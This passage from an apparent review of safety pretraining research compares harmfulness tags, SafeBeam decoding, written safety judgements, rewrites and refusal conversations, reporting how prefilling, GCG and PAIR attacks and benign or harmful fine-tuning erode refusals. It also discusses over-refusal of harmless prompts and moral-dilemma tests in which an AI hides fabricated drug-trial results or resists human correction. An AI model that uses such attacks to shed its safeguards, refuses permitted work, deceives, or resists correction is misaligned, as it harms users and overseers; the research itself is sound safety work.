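$$P(\text{tag next} \mid x_{<t}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe text} \mid x_{<t})$$

The model assigns the tag a probability of about 4% when 80% of similar passages come from unsafe text, and 0.05% when only 1% do. The developer can therefore use this probability as a running estimate of harm, without a separate classifier.

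Maini and colleagues use this estimate in a method called Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished versions of an answer, extends each with a few likely tokens and keeps the most probable results. SafeBeam adds a safety check before the last step:

1. Extend each unfinished answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each result, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
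3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable of the rest, and repeat.

Four unfinished answers with five possible extensions each give 20 candidates. SafeBeam discards ten and keeps the four most probable of the remaining ten. As published, it has to run the model on all 20 candidates to get their tag probabilities, while ordinary beam search runs it only on the four it keeps.

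The rule also compares candidates only with each other, so it discards half of them even if all 20 are harmless and keeps some even if all 20 are harmful. It can select a safer continuation only if the model has generated one. And anyone who downloads the model can generate text without applying the rule.

Sometimes the model produces the tag itself, and generation stops. Sam, Goyal and colleagues suggest replacing such an answer with a standard refusal (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026). Refusing a harmless request this way is another form of over-refusal, and they count these cases separately. They also found that including the tags from the start of pre-training worked best with SafeBeam, but not generally with ordinary sampling.

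Maini and colleagues tested whether the tag has to be part of pre-training. They introduced it to one model during pre-training and to another only during supervised fine-tuning, after standard pre-training. They then fine-tuned both on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to see whether this harmless training would weaken their safety. Afterwards, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model that learned the tag in pre-training and about 30% for the other.

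This gap probably overstates the effect of timing. The 8% matches the result for the complete SafeLM recipe, which also included rewritten harmful pages, refusals and moral lessons in the pre-training data. The other model's pre-training was "standard", so it probably had none of that material. The model with early tags was also trained on tags during SFT, so the comparison is between tagging in both stages and tagging in SFT alone.

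Other results from the same paper help separate these effects. After the same mathematics training, a model with none of the measures had an ASR of 38.8%, and one with the data changes but no tag had 20.0%. If the two models in the stage test did differ in this way, adding the tag in SFT lowered the ASR by about 9 points, and adding it in pre-training lowered it by about 12. The second reduction is larger, especially relative to its starting point, but the gap between the two reductions is much smaller than the gap between ASRs of 8% and 30%. The second reduction probably also includes the effect of SafeBeam.

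Maini and colleagues tried inserting the tag at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. They didn't test whether tags would work better next to the harmful passage than at random positions.

### Written safety judgements

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that placing tags at random is a weakness, because a tag can come before the content it is supposed to mark. Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, adds a short written judgement after every passage, including safe ones.

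They also argue that deleting text can't stop a model from working out harmful information for itself. To show this, they trained models with 135 million parameters on statements about an invented world of drugs and medical outcomes. Asking what a drug does was always allowed, but asking which drug would cause a dangerous outcome counted as harmful. A filter removed every statement that answered a harmful question but kept statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", because patients need to know about side effects.

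The filtered model could still reverse those statements. It learned during SFT to refuse harmful questions, but an attack that wrote the first word of its answer extracted the dangerous information 30.6% of the time. After benign fine-tuning, ordinary questions extracted it 43.2% of the time. Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model with safety judgements answered 75.0% of permitted questions correctly, and the first-word attack succeeded 7.6% of the time and benign fine-tuning 2.2%.

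For real text, Li, Tang and colleagues split documents into passages of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. They used a small classifier to label each passage as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. They inserted the label after the passage, and followed each unsafe label with the end-of-text token, which teaches the model to stop there. They added the same kind of labels to the SFT answers, starting with a judgement of the user's request.

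The finished model writes these judgements as it answers and stops if it labels a passage unsafe. This works with ordinary decoding. But the judgement comes after the passage, so the model may already have written something harmful. In one published example, it starts to explain how to break into a car before it labels the answer as illegal and stops. A developer could hold back each passage until its label appears, though this would add a short delay.

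The main models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of English educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. Supervised fine-tuning also used only English and included refusals for every model. All the models refused nearly all direct harmful requests, so the useful comparison is how they handled attacks.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and has the model continue. GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, as judged by another language model.

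| Model | Prefilling | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety judgements | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Judgements in pre-training only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Judgements in SFT only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Judgements in both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| SafeLM | 60.9 | 24.9 | 23.6 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT. Using judgements in pre-training alone didn't help the assistant, probably because ordinary SFT answers contain no judgements and the model stopped writing them. They did help before SFT, lowering the base model's ASR on a test of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%. Using judgements in both stages more than halved the success rate of prefilling compared with using them in SFT alone, so pre-training did add something. But as with conditional training, the model with early labels also saw far more of them.

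The comparison with SafeLM is less controlled. SafeLM trained on about six times as many tokens and had different post-training, and the results in the table appear to come from ordinary decoding, without SafeBeam. SafeLM also refused more harmless requests. The judge rated 88.7% of its answers to ordinary instructions as helpful, compared with 96.0% for the model with safety judgements and 93.7% for the model without them. The judgements had little effect on general ability. The model with them averaged 46.8% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 47.6% for the model without them.

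Early labels also made the model better at spotting harm. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses when both stages included judgements and 80.4% when only SFT did, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. The benefit may shrink as models grow. Li, Tang and colleagues tested sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Using judgements in both stages was always best, but the models with judgements only in SFT improved quickly with size. If that continues, a developer might need to label only the last part of the corpus, which would save a lot of GPU time. Labelling 100 billion tokens took about 3,200 GPU hours, and at the same rate a corpus as large as the one for Apertus 1.0 would take 480,000.

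The method resists fine-tuning only if the developer controls the fine-tuning process. In the main tests, Li, Tang and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own SFT examples into the user's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a judgement. Under these conditions, the attack success rate after training on school mathematics was zero, and models that had learned the judgements only in SFT also did well. Labels introduced before SFT made a clear difference only when the user trained the model on harmful answers.

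Someone who downloads the model can skip both precautions. Without them, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 20.8% after the mathematics training and to 79.5% after training on harmful answers. Another version added a short hint about the next passage to each judgement. Prefilling succeeded only 0.3% of the time against this version, but mathematics training without the precautions still raised its ASR from zero to 33.5%.

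## Can a model be taught during pre-training to refuse and to explain harm?

The harmfulness tag is only one part of SafeLM's training method. Maini and colleagues also rewrote milder harmful text to explain the harm, and turned the worst of it into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. In their English experiments, these changes to the corpus roughly halved how often a small model complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics. The model still complied with some harmful requests, and in one outside test it refused a third of harmless ones.

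### From web page to moral lesson

The recipe starts with a guide for scoring text from 0 to 5 based on its worst element. Text suitable for any reader gets 0. Mild swearing or a mention of alcohol gets 1, and a sarcastic insult or casual medical advice gets 2. Stereotypes and moderate violence get 3, slurs and detailed references to crime get 4, and threats, hate speech and instructions for illegal acts get 5.

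Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to score a sample of English web pages with this guide. For the full corpus, they combined a smaller language model with a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples, and kept the higher of the two scores. On held-out pages, the pair flagged 95% of the pages GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, while a profanity checker flagged only 3%. The pair also scored many harmless pages above 0, which the researchers accepted so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Another model they tested for scoring gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

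Maini and colleagues then took the text that scored 1 to 3 and had Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, rewrite it for middle-school students. They told the model to keep the main ideas, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The format varied at random and included podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between friends. They had earlier asked for summaries, which lost too much detail. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better.

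One of the original pages describes a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota in 1920. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a similar old picture, and the parent explains that it shows racist violence and that everyone deserves kindness. The published part of the conversation leaves out the place, the year and the fact that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. So a rewrite can lose facts even when the model is instructed to keep them.

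The researchers instead turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something based on the harmful content, and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and suggests an alternative where there is one. For variety, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and roles such as "student" and "teacher".

Llama 3.1-8B then turned these conversations into moral education texts, which read like articles on an educational website. A conversation in which the assistant refuses to help someone read a partner's private messages might become a short article about privacy and trust.

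The refusal conversations look much like supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, so this counts as a pre-training method mainly because of when the model sees them and how many there are.

The 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*. The corpus combined English educational web pages with code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens, though Maini and colleagues in one place put their synthetic data at 300 billion.

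### Which texts made the difference?

Maini and colleagues trained models on several versions of the corpus, each adding one more kind of safety text, to separate the effects of each kind. Every model then went through SFT that included refusals, followed by benign fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the benign fine-tuning, along with average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

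| Pre-training text | ASR after mathematics training (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Text that scored 0, plus rewrites | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1 | Not given |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |

Keeping only the safest text made the result worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but the difference is only five points and seems to come from one training run per corpus, so some of it may be chance. The filter was also so strict that a single mild swear word excluded a page.

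This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering kept models from learning about a dangerous subject, because many requests in the SafeLM tests need no special knowledge. One published example asks for a social media campaign that ridicules overweight people. A model can write that if it knows what a campaign looks like and that people can be cruel about weight, and no realistic filter would remove both from the training data.

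Adding the rewrites lowered the ASR by 10.2 points compared with the safest text alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with unfiltered web text. Refusal conversations then lowered it by another 8.5 points, and moral education by 5.1. Moral education's reduction was the smallest of the three, although Maini and colleagues describe it as the largest. Their chart of the same experiment shows a final ASR of 23.0%, which would reduce moral education's contribution to 2.1 points.

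Moral education came last, when there was less harm left to reduce, and nobody tested it without the refusals. It also increased the total amount of safety text, so a model trained on the same number of extra tokens of refusal conversations might have done just as well.

General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, was 35.2% with unfiltered text, 34.6% with only the safest text and 33.0% once Maini and colleagues added the rewrites. These results don't support their argument that rewriting keeps facts that deletion would lose, but the differences are small and the test may not cover the sensitive subjects the rewrites were meant to preserve.

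Li, Tang and colleagues found the opposite in their invented world of drugs and outcomes, where deletion worked better than rewriting. Their rewrites described the dangerous outcomes as dangerous. The model trained on rewrites revealed the harmful information in response to ordinary questions 62.0% of the time after benign fine-tuning, and in response to the first-word attack 43.0% of the time, both well above the filtered model's rates.

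The results probably differ because the two experiments tested different kinds of harm. In the invented world, the harmful thing is a fact (which drug causes heart failure), and a model that reads the fact with a warning attached still learns the fact. In the SafeLM tests, harm often depends on what the model will write. Rewriting seems better suited to the second kind of harm, unless it also removes the dangerous detail.

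Maini and colleagues report as their main result that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop depends on the harmfulness tag and SafeBeam decoding as well as the training texts.

### Before and after safety training

Maini and colleagues also compared standard and safety pre-training at three points: in the base model, after SFT with refusals, and after the mathematics training. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

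| Stage | Standard pre-training | Safety pre-training | Safety pre-training with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After SFT | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After school mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

The standard base model had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 44%, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained base model using SafeBeam. Without SafeBeam, the safety-pretrained model's ASR was 28.8%, about a third lower than the standard model's. SafeBeam accounts for more than half of the total reduction before the mathematics training and about half after it.

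After SFT, all the ASRs were close to zero. About 10% of the SFT data was refusals, which lowered the ASR on direct requests far more than the whole pre-training recipe had. The test had also become too easy to distinguish the models, since ASRs of 1.6% and 0.7% are nearly the same.

The gap reopened after the mathematics training. The standard model's ASR rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, a factor of 24, although Maini and colleagues say it nearly quadrupled. They call the increase for the safety-pretrained models marginal, which is reasonable for the model with SafeBeam, but without SafeBeam the ASR rose by more than 22 points.

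Another way to measure durability is to ask how much of the improvement from SFT the mathematics training undid:

$$\text{share undone} = \frac{A_{\text{maths}} - A_{\text{SFT}}}{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Each A is the ASR at the stage named. The share is 88% for standard pre-training, 79% for safety pre-training and 72% with SafeBeam. These figures are rough, because the researchers tested base models by having them complete harmful texts and tested the assistants with requests. But they suggest that SFT was only slightly more durable in the safety-pretrained models. Most of their final advantage was already there in the base model. Mathematics training returned every model's ASR most of the way to its starting level, which was lower for the safety-pretrained models.

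This is good evidence that refusals learned in SFT can be fragile, at least in a small English model. A near-zero ASR just after SFT is a poor guide to how the model will behave after further training, even on harmless data. For a developer who only lets people prompt the model, though, the middle row matters most, where the pre-training recipe added almost no protection against direct requests.

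The experiment can't show whether safety pre-training is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because none of the models were trained with RLHF. On their project page, Maini and colleagues describe SafeLM as "natively safe before any RLHF", which refers to the order of training. The effects of RLHF might last longer than those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because RLHF also teaches a model which answers to avoid, or mathematics training might undo them just as quickly. To find out, researchers would need to train a standard model with SFT and RLHF, then train it on the same mathematics problems.

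### "Alignment is not unlearning"

From these results, Maini and colleagues conclude that alignment is not unlearning, meaning that post-training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing what the model learned in pre-training. The mathematics test fits this conclusion well. School mathematics problems don't teach a model to write abuse, so the ability must have survived SFT.

But it survived in SafeLM too. After training on the same problems, the safety-pretrained model complied with 23.0% of harmful requests under ordinary decoding. The recipe isn't designed to remove all the knowledge behind such answers, since the rewrites are meant to keep sensitive facts. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful answers mixed with a few of its own SFT examples. Its ASR still rose above 75%, and stayed above 60% with SafeBeam.

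ASR is also a poor measure of unlearning, since a model can refuse to give information it has learned. The fine-tuning tests in *Deep Ignorance* measured unlearning more directly, and the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for much longer than models with post-training safeguards. That supports the idea that post-training doesn't make a model unlearn, but it favors deleting text from the pre-training data, which was the worst option in the SafeLM experiment.

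A more ordinary explanation for the fragility of SFT is that models often forget earlier training when they learn something new. Developers can reduce this forgetting by repeating some of the old data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using models of 3 billion parameters pre-trained on 500 billion tokens of mostly English text. For some models, the data included short first-person reflections on right and wrong throughout pre-training, and for others it included none.

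After SFT, the researchers trained each model on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The ASR on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and models that had seen the reflections from the start were not clearly more resistant. When the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from SFT into the chemistry data, the ASR returned to about 2% for every model, including those with no safety text in pre-training.

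This doesn't refute the SafeLM result, because reflections differ from refusals and rewrites. The reflections also had a more lasting effect on how the models chose between values in moral dilemmas. But it means that a developer who controls all later training may have a much cheaper option than rewriting 100 billion tokens. Safety pre-training has a stronger case for open models, whose users may not add safety examples to their own training data.

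The SafeLM experiments also do not show whether the safety text must be present from the start of pre-training. Sam and colleagues later varied when it first appears.

### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

A model that has read many refusals might refuse harmless requests as well. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 requests from PHTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful or concern controversial subjects. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was helpful, unhelpful, or a partial or full refusal. The safety-pretrained model gave more helpful answers than the standard one, and they concluded that the method doesn't seem to increase over-refusal. In their introduction, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

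*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) also found that SafeLM models refused few of 50 harmless prompts, though one of the researchers had helped develop SafeLM.

Minder and colleagues got a very different result on OR-Bench and XSTest, two sets of English prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement, because a model that answers ordinary questions can still refuse one about how to "kill" a computer process. Maini and colleagues also compared SafeLM with a different baseline, a standard model with the same SFT, and SafeLM could refuse a third of these prompts and still do better than that model.

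Minder and colleagues then applied their own SFT to SafeLM's base model instead. Over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but the ASR rose. Both SFT sets drew safety prompts from two public datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. For the new set, a model following a list of moral principles wrote different answers to these prompts, and the general prompts came from another source.

Both cases used the same base model, so the change in SFT must have caused the drop of nearly 16 points. SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests therefore seem to come largely from its SFT and not from the refusal conversations in pre-training. The same change raised the ASR, so some of the finished assistant's resistance to harmful requests also came from SafeLM's SFT.

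## Does it matter when in pre-training the safety text appears?

SafeLM trained on safety text from the first token to the last, so its results don't show whether the early safety text was necessary. Two later projects, both using mostly or entirely English text, varied when the safety text began. Starting early improved decoding guided by the harmfulness tag and choices in moral dilemmas. Under ordinary decoding, models generally refused harmful requests at least as well when the safety text began partway through pre-training or only in midtraining.

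### Starting SafeLM's data later

Sam and colleagues trained English models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model got the SafeLM mixture of rewrites, refusals, moral lessons and tagged harmful text from the start. Two others got it after 20% and 60% of the tokens, and until then trained only on text that had passed the safety filter. A fourth never got it. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which included refusals, followed by benign fine-tuning on the GSM8K school mathematics problems.

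The researchers plot the attack success rates (ASRs) but don't print the values. Their chart scales end at 35% for base models, 6% after SFT and 60% after the mathematics training, which are rough upper limits for each stage. The model with safety text from the start repeats the SafeLM set-up, so the closest available figures are the ASRs that Maini and colleagues reported for SafeLM, such as 23.0% after the mathematics training under ordinary decoding.

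The table shows which starting point gave the lowest ASR. GCG is the automated attack that searches for text to add to a request.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After SFT | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

For ordinary sampling after school mathematics, Sam and colleagues give three different answers for the best starting point: about 20% in the results text, 0% or 20% in the chart caption, and 20% or 60% in the summary. The most defensible reading is 20%, since all three include it, but the differences around it are probably small. Their general conclusion that earlier is better fits the SafeBeam results well and the ordinary sampling results only loosely. It is clearer that some safety text is better than none, since the base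 model that received none was the least safe.

The two decoding methods probably work best with different starts because they use different things the model has learned. SafeBeam relies on the model's predictions of the harmfulness tag, and starting at 0% gives the model the most tagged text. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe web text using the models' internal activations. These classifiers were most accurate on the models with the earliest start, and starting early helped more when the data included tags.

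Ordinary sampling picks continuations by their probability under the model and doesn't use the tag's probability. Sam and colleagues suggest that a first phase of safe, general text may make the later safety training more durable. Another possibility is that the model learns to predict the tagged documents, which are still harmful text. Starting earlier would then give it more practice at writing such text, and ordinary sampling, unlike SafeBeam, can't screen it out.

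The amount of safety text also differs between the models, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. If the mixture stayed the same once it began, the model that started at 20% saw 80% as much safety text as the one that started at 0%, and the model that started at 60% saw 40% as much. SafeBeam may therefore work better with an early start because the model has seen more tagged text. The difference in amount can't explain the results for ordinary sampling, where the models with less safety text did better.

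SafeBeam resisted the GCG attack best when the safety text started late, even though it did best with an early start in every other test. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. It may be due to the attack, which optimises a string separately for each model, or to chance. The error bands on their charts cover five rounds of sampling answers, and there seems to have been only one pre-training run for each starting point.

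Introducing safety text earlier in pre-training didn't make the models noticeably less helpful. Under ordinary sampling, models that saw it earlier complied with everyday requests slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

### Reflections from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues varied when the safety text appeared but kept the amount the same. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, dignity and preventing harm, then had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, write short first-person reflections on web documents based on these articles. The "persona" is the character who seems to speak in these reflections, and the aim is for the finished assistant to adopt that character's values.

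The researchers scored documents for harm with SafeLM's classifier and added a reflection to each one that scored 3 or more. They did the same for an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, so that the persona wouldn't appear only beside harmful text. In total, they added reflections to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. They inserted each reflection at a random point in the document, after a special token that later marked the assistant's turn in SFT. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

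They trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each:

| Version | When the model saw reflections | Treatment of harmful documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Never | Same as other text |
| Filtered | Never | Left out of the loss |
| Early | Throughout pre-training | Same as other text |
| Midtraining | Only in midtraining | Same as other text |
| Both | Throughout, then again in midtraining | Same as other text |

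The early and midtraining versions learned from the same tokens, which makes this a much better test of timing than the one by Sam and colleagues. It is still imperfect because the midtraining version had to be given the annotated documents a second time as context for the reflections, and its final stage took about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000. The version with both was also given every reflection twice.

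All five versions then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, 10% of which were about safety. The model that wrote the reflections also wrote the answers, following the same constitution.

The early reflections had their clearest effect on moral dilemmas. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. Hiding them counts as the risky choice because it is deceptive. The early version favoured risky choices 18.2 percentage points less often than the ordinary version, while adding reflections only in midtraining brought no improvement. The two versions with early reflections gave most weight to truthfulness and justice, while the others gave most weight to learning and creativity.

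The early version was also better at picking the one option out of four that followed the constitution, getting 66.7% correct compared with 55.2% for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version did best in dilemmas about whether an AI should resist being corrected by humans.

These results measure preferences between written options, which may not match what a model would write or do. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Another language model audited the dilemmas' labels and judged only 42.8% of those for risky behaviour clearly correct. The researchers kept only the dilemmas with correct labels, but the ranking of the models was the same when the others were included.

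The benefit of starting early was much larger in the larger models:

| Advantage of the early version (percentage points) | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than the ordinary version | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| Fewer risky choices than the midtraining version | About 4 | 19 |
| More correct answers to hard constitution questions than the midtraining version | About 7 | 14 |

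This is encouraging for the method, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger models were also trained on five times as much text, so it is unclear whether the extra parameters or the extra text made the difference.

Most of the early version's advantage appeared only after SFT. Just before SFT, it made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the ordinary version. The advantage on dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues used the public datasets' original answers for SFT instead of the ones based on the constitution. A developer who adds reflections early and then uses standard SFT might therefore gain little.

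The assistant did retain something from the early reflections, though. For five of the constitution's articles, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited the article, then asked the models questions to which the article was relevant. The ordinary version never cited the missing articles, but the early version still cited them at 21% of its usual rate, which it could only have learned to do in pre-training.

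### Midtraining was enough for refusals

The timing results were different for harmful requests. Minder and colleagues used eight sets of requests and attacks. For most sets, they sampled five answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. All three versions with reflections had a lower average ASR than the ordinary and filtered versions. But the two that saw reflections in midtraining resisted attacks better than the one that saw them only earlier in training, and this advantage stayed about the same in the larger models.

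Minder and colleagues think that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals learned in SFT. The much longer midtraining stage could also have contributed. Either way, a developer who mainly wants fewer harmful answers has little reason to include reflections from the first token. Midtraining can begin from an existing checkpoint, and here it took about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 6,300 for a full pre-training run. Both schedules also require producing the reflections, which took about 13,000 GPU-hours.

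SFT affected refusals more than the timing did. The version with both early and midtraining reflections had an average ASR of 12% after SFT on answers based on the constitution, and 39% after SFT on the original answers to the same prompts. At the smaller size, the five versions ranged from 13.9% to 19.4% with the constitution-based answers, and from 35.1% to 43.7% with the original ones. Changing the answers moved every model's ASR by at least 15 points, while changing the pre-training version moved it by less than 9.

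Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the SFT data from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of examples the same. The ASR dropped sharply when they added the first safety examples, but fell little further beyond 5%, or 15,000 examples. The versions with reflections had lower ASRs than the others at every setting, including 0%. The 0% setting still included some guidance about values, because the answers to ordinary requests also followed the constitution. Adding safety examples had little effect on results on the moral dilemmas.

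The benefit also depended on the content of the reflections, not just on adding well-written text. In tests on the smaller models, Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with summaries of the documents or with third-person comments. These models resisted attacks slightly better than the ordinary version but were no better at following the constitution.

The filtered version did worse than the versions with reflections, but this is weak evidence about careful filtering. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that the classifier had given the highest harm score, it confirmed that score for only 2.7% and rated 61% as benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets and records of who owns a web domain. The filtered version did not learn from any such text, but the other versions did. The narrower filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a different aim, to remove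 knowledge of one subject.

The finding about midtraining reversed the preliminary results the team had published from the smaller models, in which early reflections protected better against attacks than reflections in midtraining. Readers objected that the main chart had no error bars and that many of the tests were saturated, meaning even the ordinary model scored almost perfectly. One reader pointed out that most of the difference came from a single test that reworded requests persuasively. The ordinary and early models had an ASR of 0% on it, and the midtraining and filtered models had about 6%. If this was the same set of 50 prompts as in the full paper, 6% is three prompts.

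The team added error bars. They acknowledged that some overlapped and agreed that the tests were quite saturated, but they still thought the signal was clear. A reader also asked whether the filtered model's poor result was just noise. The team replied that they claimed only that filtering had no benefit, not that it did harm.

The readers' caution was justified, because in the full paper, which used more tests and different SFT data, midtraining matched or slightly beat an early start at both sizes. The new tests included PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. PAIR succeeded on 45% of requests on average across the five 3-billion-parameter versions, while two of the older tests still succeeded on less than 1%. The paper also has error bars throughout, but they cover only variation between test questions, not mistakes by the judge or differences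 between repeated training runs of the same model.

### Do early refusals survive later training?

The strongest argument for starting early is that the effects might survive later training. Minder and colleagues found this for values but not for refusals. After the further training on chemistry material, all the models did worse on the dilemmas and constitution questions, but the versions with early reflections still scored higher than the others. On direct harmful requests, the attack success rate rose to between 20% and 60%, with no clear benefit from an early start. Replaying safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data undid the damage in every version.

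That conflicts with the SafeLM results. Maini and colleagues found that safety pre-training left a model with a much lower ASR after school mathematics, and Sam and colleagues found their clearest benefit from earlier safety text at the same stage. The experiments differ in many ways, though:

| | SafeLM experiments | Synthetic Persona Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
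| Safety text | Rewrites, refusals, moral lessons and tags | Short first-person reflections |
| Amount of safety text | More than 100 billion tokens | 2.7 billion tokens |
| Later training | School mathematics | Chemistry teaching material |
| Harmful requests in the test | Four standard sets | 100 direct requests |
| How answers count | Average over sampled answers (Sam and colleagues) | Worst of five answers |

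The way of counting answers accounts for part of the difference in the ASRs. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is:

$$P(\text{at least one harmful answer}) = 1-(1-p)^5$$

This gives 23% when p is 5% and 41% when p is 10%. If every request were equally likely to succeed, an ASR of 20% to 60% could correspond to only about 4% to 17% of individual answers. Real requests vary, so the true figures are probably higher. The 20% to 60% range doesn't show that these models became less safe than SafeLM did. But all five versions used the same counting rule, so the rule doesn't easily explain why early reflections failed to protect refusals.

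The kind of safety text offers a better explanation. SafeLM's corpus contained many conversations in which an assistant turned down a request, whereas the reflections only commented on documents. Most of SafeLM's advantage after the mathematics training was already present in its base model. If later training mainly weakens what a model learned in SFT, SafeLM may still refuse because its pre-training data included refusals, while a model trained on reflections has no such examples. Both projects would then be evidence that refusals learned in SFT are fragile, and their results would differ only because of what each model learned in pre-training.

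One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Minder and colleagues tried a version in which the reflections gave reasons for refusing, and it resisted attacks less well than the standard version. But they ran that test on the smaller models before any later training, and giving reasons for a refusal isn't the same as refusing a user in a conversation.

SafeLM also had nearly 40 times as much safety text, which alone might explain its greater durability. The chemistry training may also have been harsher than the mathematics training. It didn't erase every difference between the models, since their ASRs still ranged from 20% to 60%, but it may have hidden a modest benefit from the early reflections. Chance is another possible explanation, because with only 100 requests, an ASR of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even before accounting for differences between training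 runs.

The main fine-tuning tests by Li, Tang and colleagues can't settle the question because the new training data also included some of the original SFT examples.

Minder and colleagues have already applied their own SFT to SafeLM's base model. Training the resulting model and their own model on the same chemistry material, without replaying safety examples, would show whether SafeLM's refusals really last longer or whether the mathematics training was just a milder test.

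## How well do fine-tuning and preference training reduce harm across languages?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) have lowered toxicity and attack success rates (ASRs) in dozens of languages, including some that were missing from the safety data. It is less clear how well training on English examples alone works. It has transferred well to other languages in tests of toxic continuation, but in tests of refusal the results have depended on the model.

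### English examples and toxic continuations

By 2024, several studies had found that English safety training transferred poorly to other languages. Assistants that refused a harmful request in English often answered it in translation. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that English preference training did reduce toxic continuations in other languages. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a harmless continuation to prefer and a toxic one to reject.

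They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, designed to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. A continuation counted as toxic if the Perspective API scored it above 0.5. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

These figures, like the worst-of-five count that Minder and colleagues used, are much higher than the share of individual texts that were toxic. The same rough calculation puts that share at about 2.5% before training and 0.16% after, so the relative drop is large by either measure.

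The larger models improved less. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic text fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the two smallest models but under 2% of those of the others, so the difference may not be due to size. Training also made the text somewhat less fluent, and the larger models' continuations became less varied.

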